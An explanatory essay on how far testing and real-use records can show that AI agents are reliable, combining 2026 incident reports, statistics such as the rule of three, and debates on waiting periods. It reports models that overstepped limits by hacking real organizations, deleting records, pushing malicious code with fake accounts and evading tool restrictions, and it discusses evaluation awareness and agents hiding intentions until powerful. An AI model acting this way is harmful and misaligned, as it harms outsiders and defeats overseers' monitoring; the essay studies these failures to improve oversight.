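Most published scores give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured how consistently models answer correctly over repeated tries. Their 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated the chance that it would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total.

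The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because each made some of its errors on the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

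If the refund agent always accepts a certain forged receipt, one test with that receipt will reveal the fault. If it accepts the receipt one time in six, a single test will miss the fault 83% of the time, and ten tests will all miss it 16% of the time.

Testing an agent on similar cases can miss failures. When one of the top 12 models made any mistakes in a group of four variants, they were usually on only one variant, and it got the other three right on every try. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

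These are not error rates for agents. The questions need a single reply and no tools, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer errors. An agent on a long task might do worse, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps, or better, because it can check its work. Individual human raters also made mistakes, and correctly answered about 91% of the questions they tried.

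### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three conditions that must hold before a good test result can show that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, their tasks must be good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and they must have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought the first condition was especially hard to meet for AI acting on its own, because it may find ways to cause harm that people would not consider, and the events of 2026 gave this view some support.

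Developers test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so they can see everything the model can do. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

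| Model | What it did outside the test | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's system, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | Part of a copy of the internet, until it realized otherwise |
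| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

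Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. The rate was almost unchanged, at 67%, when a record showed that the company was a long-established business. It fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit instruction from the operator. So a clear statement of which systems were off limits would probably have prevented that incident.

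The internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, which makes it look like the good example of the four. When Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about one time in twenty. The good behavior in the original record was mostly luck, and a reviewer with only that record could not have known this.

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The lack of impossible tasks may be an especially important gap. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. It attacked an outside system only after the command for ending the exercise didn't work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes another exercise that an error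 had made unsolvable. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to access the institute's own systems. If every task in a set of tests has a permitted solution, the results won't show what the agent does when there isn't one, a situation that is common in real work.

Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These are fair points, but its new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. An observed-behavior gate that relied on those monitors would have recorded a clean run. Late discovery is a related problem. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which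 took place in January, until August.

### The UK institute's replay

AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The Record reported that the institute also acknowledged that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

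Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode from the moment before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding as many as 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so its actions could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

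With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it proceeded with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An agent's answers about what it should do can be poor evidence of what it will do. Mythos 5 would usually have passed a gate that consisted of asking it whether attacking the maintainer was acceptable. The researchers suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to check.

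They then tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
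| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but their records differ. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it could not see how to succeed, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier.

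An agent's results also depend heavily on how the test is designed. In Anthropic's own simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two tests use different scenarios and count different actions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gate with a 5% limit on such behavior would have let Opus 5 through on the institute's test and stopped it on Anthropic's.

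In both sets of results, the newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic credits changes in training, and found that more alignment training, which teaches models to act as their developers intend, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. The institute says only that it cannot separate the two explanations, which could both be partly right, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement.

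### Volkswagen's test mode

The best-established case of a product that behaved well because it detected a test is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which involved no AI. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected such signs, it ran the emissions controls fully, and at other times it cut them back.

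Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

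Comparing the same car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road exposed the problem, whereas more laboratory tests would have produced more passes. The European Union has required road tests for approving new models since September 2017. These tests restrict temperature, altitude and speed, and at first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit and still pass. They cover fewer conditions than real driving, but they are much harder for software to recognize than laboratory tests on rollers.

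Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test mode on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to treat tests differently as a side effect of training. Nobody can find this by reading the code, because the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training.

### How do researchers measure evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to look for suspicion in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. By this measure, awareness is very common in the newest models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the institute's supply-chain scenarios,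 the older Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of cases.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the supply-chain exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a clearer case from UK testing. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but voiced its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so anyone who tracked only the chain of thought would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

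Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the company's method for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

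#### Awareness and conduct

A model may write that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the statement does not prove that its behavior changed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the UK scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

Anthropic's internal measure is more informative because it requires a link to a choice. But as cheema objects, the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 audits, all among the 570 in which awareness played no part. If it would have behaved the same way in the other 430 without that awareness, its true rate of misbehavior is 0.6%. If awareness prevented misbehavior in all 430, the true rate is about 44%. The second figure is an extreme case, but the 43% score alone does not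 rule it out.

Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its target is simulated, and so look worse in the test than it would be in real use. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its alignment. Both thoughts can occur in the same transcript, so a single awareness score could hide two opposite effects.

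A better approach is to change a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behavior changes. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and that adding it reduced such behavior. This is good evidence that awareness of a test can improve conduct, though the models were older and the size of the effect may be different now. METR's proposed survey of misbehavior would also let developers compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and in real work.

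Evaluation awareness weakens good test results more than bad ones. If Mythos 5.2 behaves well while suspecting a test, it may behave well in general, or only when it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behavior because the model says the situation is simulated. Models also say this about real situations. OpenAI has reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in its real internal traffic. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 real tasks a day might treat 76 of them as simulated.

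### From low stakes to high stakes

Real use avoids some of the problems of testing, but some AI safety researchers argue that a record of good behavior in low-stakes use is still weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the stakes are high. An agent with little power has reason to behave well whatever its aims, because people would notice misconduct and shut it down. It loses that reason once it has enough power to resist being shut down. Developers can't safely give an agent that much power to see what it does. A simulation doesn't fully solve this, because they would need to know that the agent responds to a simulated opportunity as it would to a real one.

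Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent would abuse great power if it had it. If a bad agent were certain to behave perfectly until it had that power, a clean record would be equally likely from a good agent and a bad one, so the chance would stay at 5% however long the record got. If a bad agent instead had only a 20% chance of getting through the early period without a visible slip, a clean record would lower the chance that the agent is bad to about 1%. Much of the disagreement is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

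Those who reply to the argument think an agent hiding bad intentions would probably slip. Stakes will rise gradually, as agents move from short coding tasks to longer projects and then to managing other agents. It would be odd if agents that fail at many things never failed at hiding their intentions. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* give this some support, since models that can't always count mugs correctly would presumably struggle to keep up a pretense through millions of tasks. A change of setting also often makes no difference. For example, a machine that works in one country usually works in another. High stakes may change how agents behave, but a difference in setting isn't enough to show that they do.

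Early slips may not give developers enough warning to prevent a serious failure later. Models are becoming more consistent, so slips may get rarer just as the stakes rise. Developers may also respond to a slip by training the model until the visible problem goes away, leaving a less visible one behind. They would then have had plenty of warnings, but their last fix would still get its first real test when failure was no longer tolerable.

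An agent can have a spotless record because it has never had a harmful option that would work. The UK results suggest that an agent's ability can affect whether it acts harmfully, even without a hidden plan. Mythos 5 was apparently trying to finish its exercise, not to seize power. Harmful attempts rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers think greater capability may partly explain the increase.

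How well an agent's record predicts its later behavior therefore depends on what changes. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $500, the agent will be doing the same job with larger sums, so its record is still useful, although fraudsters may try harder. If the retailer gives the agent control of the company bank account, the agent will have options it never had before, and two years of correct refunds will be very weak evidence of how it will use those options.

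### The Human Substitution Test

The Human Substitution Test is a thought experiment for judging an evaluation by replacing the AI with a competent person who has their own aims and knows they may be evaluated. If the evaluation would not work on that person, it works on the AI only because the AI is not yet able, or not inclined, to defeat it.

A language exam works for translators because an applicant who wants the job has no reason to hide a knowledge of French. But to guard against dishonest cashiers, banks install cameras, require two signatures and audit the accounts instead of relying on an honesty exam. Similarly, countries rely on courts, term limits and the separation of powers, and do not test politicians for corruption before they take office. Institutions restrain powerful people mainly by checking what they do, and they should not expect a test to settle whether an AI deserves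 power.

People do rely on good records. A professor may stop checking a student's results closely after years of honest work, and parents choose a babysitter with a good reputation. But this trust takes a long time to build and usually covers tasks similar to those already done. A security clearance is more like a test given beforehand, and some people who held one have still sold secrets.

Another objection is that researchers can test an AI in ways they can't test a person. They can restart it from the same moment with no memory of earlier tests, change one piece of evidence and run it again. Järviniemi and colleagues did this 225 times for each model. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, although current methods give only a partial picture. But an AI may notice signs of a test that a person would miss.

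The thought experiment is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it does not show that tests are useless now. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 60% of the institute's scenarios, which a careful human attacker would be very unlikely to do. Tests can still catch many problems in models that do not hide them, but they will become less informative as models get better at recognizing tests.

### Tests built from real use

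If a model can tell invented cases from real ones, an obvious remedy is to test it on real ones. OpenAI does this in its production evaluations. It takes a past conversation between a user and one of its models, removes the model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacement, which no user sees, for problems such as deception.

The method helps with all three causes of failure. Users have already supplied the situations, so testers don't have to think of them, and the conversations look like real use because they come from it. In its work on GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information, a fault that few testers would have thought to look for. The company can also rerun the same conversation many times, which would help reveal unreliable behavior.

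The retailer could similarly test a new version of its refund agent on last month's requests. This resembles shadow mode but would take an afternoon instead of a month.

Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots. Once the new agent takes a step that the old one didn't, the stored record no longer shows what would have happened next, so the tester has to simulate it. OpenAI has tried this with the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. The UK replay of the July incident used the same idea and ran into its main weakness, which is that agents can recognize the simulation. GPT-6 Astra did so often enough that the researchers left the model out of their main analysis.

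Stored conversations also cover only what people have already let AI do. If no agent has controlled the retailer's bank account, there are no past cases to replay, so production evaluations cannot settle the argument about high stakes. Because no real money moves in these evaluations, they are still process gates under the definitions used here, although their cases are much closer to real use than invented ones.

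Developers can check how realistic such a test is by comparing how often the model says it suspects a test in the replayed tasks and in real traffic, where OpenAI's figure was 0.76%. A much higher rate in the replays would show that the model can tell them from real use. A similar rate would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may recognize a test without saying so, as Opus 4.6 did. A stronger check is to use the replays to predict how often each kind of misconduct will occur after release, then count how often it does. The same kind of comparison between test results and real use exposed Volkswagen, and it works whether or not the model mentions a test.

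## How much good behavior must be observed, and what goes unrecorded?

A company that counts an agent's failures after release has to decide how many cases to observe. Suppose the retailer will raise its refund agent's limit only if the agent wrongly pays fewer than one refund in 1,000, and the agent has paid 500 refunds without a mistake. That record is encouraging but weak evidence, as 500 patients without a serious reaction would be in Utah's acne pilot.

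### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's chance of failing on any one case. Its chance of succeeding once is 1 − p, and its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants n to be large enough that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would rarely pass by luck. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

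n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p. So n is about 3/p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time for the clean record at 100 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 30 days |
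| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | 8 years |

A single failure raises the required n by more than half, to about 4.74/p. The retailer must now include the probability that a bad agent would have at most one failure, so the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. With two failures, n is about 6.3/p.

The 95% confidence in these figures means that an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass the test only 5% of the time. The chance that an agent that passed is good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the agent was to be good before the test.

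The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent, conditions stay the same, and somebody notices every failure. Cases can be less independent than they appear. If the retailer's 3,000 refunds came from 300 product recalls, with ten nearly identical requests in each, the agent would probably treat all ten alike. The retailer would then have closer to 300 independent cases, which rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100. Conditions also change, so a clean record from February is weak evidence about the week after Christmas, when the shop has more returns and temporary staff.

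### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because telling two similar rates apart requires much more data than ruling out a high one.

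The figure of 12.5 years is out of date because fleets have grown. By September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had logged about 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, nearly half the distance required if there are no deaths. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison should count this one. That raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

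The record is already long enough to be useful for less extreme harms. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million of those miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. A company that cannot wait for evidence on the worst outcome can learn a lot from milder, more frequent ones, as long as their rates tend to rise and fall together.

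### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aircraft software has a much stricter target, often less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why nobody could demonstrate this by running the software.

They also estimated how long a clean record is likely to continue. If a program has run for t hours without failing and there is no other reason to think it reliable, its chance of surviving another s hours is roughly t/(t + s), so it has about a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled 3,000 refunds correctly has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in the next 3,000. This is consistent with having ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because even an agent that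 fails only once in 5,000 cases will often make a mistake in the next 3,000.

Other evidence can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the retailer thinks that its agent either fails once in 1,000 cases or practically never fails, and wants to be 95% sure that it is the second kind. Under Bayes' rule, each clean refund raises the odds that it is. The retailer would need about 2,940 clean refunds if it started out thinking the two were equally likely, but about 1,560 if careful testing had already made it 80% confident in the agent.

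The danger is that the starting odds alone can determine the result. A retailer that begins 95% confident needs no refunds as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection to claims about aircraft software. They argued that an engineer can conclude from a few thousand hours of testing that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours only if the engineer was almost as sure of it before the testing began. The retailer should therefore be able to justify its starting figure of 80%, for example by showing how often earlier agents that passed the same tests turned out well.

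### Stopping when the record looks good

The retailer also has to decide in advance when it will stop counting. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean refunds, sees one mistake, and extends the test to about 4,740, the number needed when one mistake is allowed. Either number is correct if the test is planned that way from the start. But the extension gives an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second mistake raises it to about 9.4%. Drug trials have the same problem when a monitoring board looks at the results several times.

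Restarting the count after each failure is worse. A software company might let an agent release code unaided once it has gone 200 releases without an outage. An agent that causes an outage in one release out of 100 will reach that streak after about 650 releases on average. Almost any agent will pass eventually if the count keeps restarting, so the company may mistake the streak for evidence of reliability. Restarting makes sense if the company has fixed the fault, but otherwise the earlier failures should stay in the calculation.

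A sequential test lets the retailer check the record as often as it likes without raising the chance of error. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two possible failure rates explain the record after every case. Suppose the retailer would accept one failure in 5,000 but not one in 1,000. A failure is five times as likely under the higher rate, so it counts heavily against the agent, while each success counts very slightly in its favor. The retailer approves the agent when the record is 19 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, and rejects it when the reverse is true.

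| Failures so far | Approve once the total reaches about | Reject if the latest failure came before about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,680 refunds | |
| 1 | 5,690 refunds | |
| 2 | 7,700 refunds | refund 340 |
| 3 | 9,710 refunds | refund 2,350 |

The thresholds already account for constant checking, and keep the chances of approving the bad agent and rejecting the good one at about 5% each. With no failures, the retailer needs about 700 more refunds than under the simple rule. In return, it can tolerate an occasional mistake and stop a poor agent early.

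Trying many rules for sending doubtful refunds to staff and reporting only the best one causes a similar problem, as does choosing a drug trial's outcome measure after the trial. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using one set of cases to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, then freezing the policy and testing it on cases that played no part in the choice. If the new cases don't support the target, the system does not qualify.

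The policy was tested on 16 agent systems that audit patient records, with 750 cases in all. Working alone, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 72.5% of the time. But to reach 76% reliability, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The policy evidently picked out Sonnet 5's mistakes more efficiently.

A target of 76% is modest, and 750 cases are too few to support a very demanding one. Even if a system and its reviewers handled all 750 correctly, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 250. The method also assumes that the cases are an independent sample of the work the agent will do. Chatrath and colleagues allow a company to add a limit on severe losses, which helps when some failures are far worse than others.

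### What does an update do to the record?

All these calculations assume the agent stays the same from the first case to the last. Developers now replace models so quickly that this assumption is hard to maintain. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 had followed by November 2026, a rate of about one new model every ten weeks.

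If the retailer makes 100 refunds a day and switches to each new model as it appears, it will collect about 7,000 refunds per version. Even if all of them are correct, it can't rule out failure rates lower than about 1 in 2,300. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the count starts again with each model. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 before the next update, it would need about 4,300 refunds a day.

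Throwing away the whole record may be too strict. If the retailer replays the last 7,000 requests through the new model and only 40 decisions change, all of them improvements or harmless, much of the old record is still relevant. The retailer could also give old cases partial credit, such as by counting 7,000 old refunds as 3,500. But the amount of credit is a judgment, and an update can break something that had always worked. The retailer would do better to give old cases less credit after a change of model than after a reworded greeting.

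### Should a new model have to wait?

AI companies have the same difficulty with the models they use for their own research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a fixed testing period. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at perhaps 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early to deal with a specific incident.

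The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. The proposal does not settle how large the penalty should be for a developer that wrongly says a model is exempt, or how quickly a public body should confirm an emergency release. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "substantially more capable" than the last one, which triggers the rule, and how similar the tested version must be to the one staff finally use.

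In his November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a narrower rule. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

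Fourteen days is longer than some outside testers have had. According to the list by miclchen, which an AI model compiled and a person only spot-checked, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR had three weeks for GPT-5. The European Union's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most serious risks, twice as many as a 14-day wait contains.

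#### Days are not cases

The evidence a waiting period provides depends on what happens during it. A developer can run millions of short tests in two weeks, but they won't reveal a fault that appears only after an agent has worked on the same project for a month, however many copies of the agent run at once. This is one reason annawang gives for lengthening the wait as models improve.

A waiting period that allows only testing will also miss faults that appear in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that the company trained for very long tasks and gave to some of its staff. Staff use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use. Running the old tests for longer would probably not have found these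 failures, so it may be better to allow limited, closely monitored use during part of the wait.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require at least 90 days of public use before a model can help build its successor. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building a more powerful one. Public use would also produce more cases to observe, and they would come from people the company did not choose. *Beware delaying public deployment* also raises concerns about companies holding models back from the public while continuing to develop and use them internally.

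But Patel also accepts that the public version might have to refuse advanced AI research, so that rivals can't use it to catch up. Ninety days of public use would then include no examples of the work the company wants to start. The record would still reveal general dishonesty or recklessness, but it would be much weaker evidence about behavior during research than its length suggests.

Waiting slows AI development, which supporters regard as the benefit. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.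 Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

### The police tip that nobody noticed

Even a long record of real use is reliable only if someone notices the failures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on October 9, 2026, reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

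Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. In the tip it submitted, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms.

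Anthropic reportedly found the tip in its logs 72 days later, on September 28. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives that date and says the notification email had gone to the police department's spam folder. The spam filter probably prevented wasted detective work, but it also meant nobody at the department would call to complain. The police called the delay unacceptable.

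Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. That seems fair for the cases it found. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behavior. This protects outsiders, but the evaluations will no longer show what the models do on real websites.

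The hacking incidents had gone unnoticed for even longer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of the first three happened in April, and that the two affected organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found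 all four known incidents and no others as serious.

This search is much better, and checking that it found the known cases again was sensible, but there were only four. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic had already found them once.

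Anthropic took more than 60 days to discover each of these failures, so a waiting period of 14 or even 60 days would have ended with a record that looked clean. Anthropic would presumably monitor a new model more closely during a formal waiting period, but that is a reason to measure how well the monitoring works.

### If only half of the failures are recorded

If the retailer's checks catch a share d of the agent's failures, the recorded failure rate is d × p, and the number of clean cases needed becomes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − dp), or about 3/(dp).

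| Share of failures caught | Clean cases needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | What 2,995 clean cases rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 5,990 | 1 in 500 |
| One in ten | 29,956 | 1 in 100 |

If the checks catch half of the failures, the retailer needs twice as many cases, and if they catch none, no number of cases is enough. The retailer usually doesn't know what share of failures the checks catch, because it can't count the ones it missed.

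An agent's operator can estimate the share of errors that go unrecorded by using two separate methods to find them. Suppose customers' complaints reveal ten wrong decisions, and an audit of the same period reveals eight, four of which were also among the complaints. The audit caught four of the ten errors known from complaints, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all errors, the eight it found imply a total of about 20. The two methods together found 14, so about six remain undetected.

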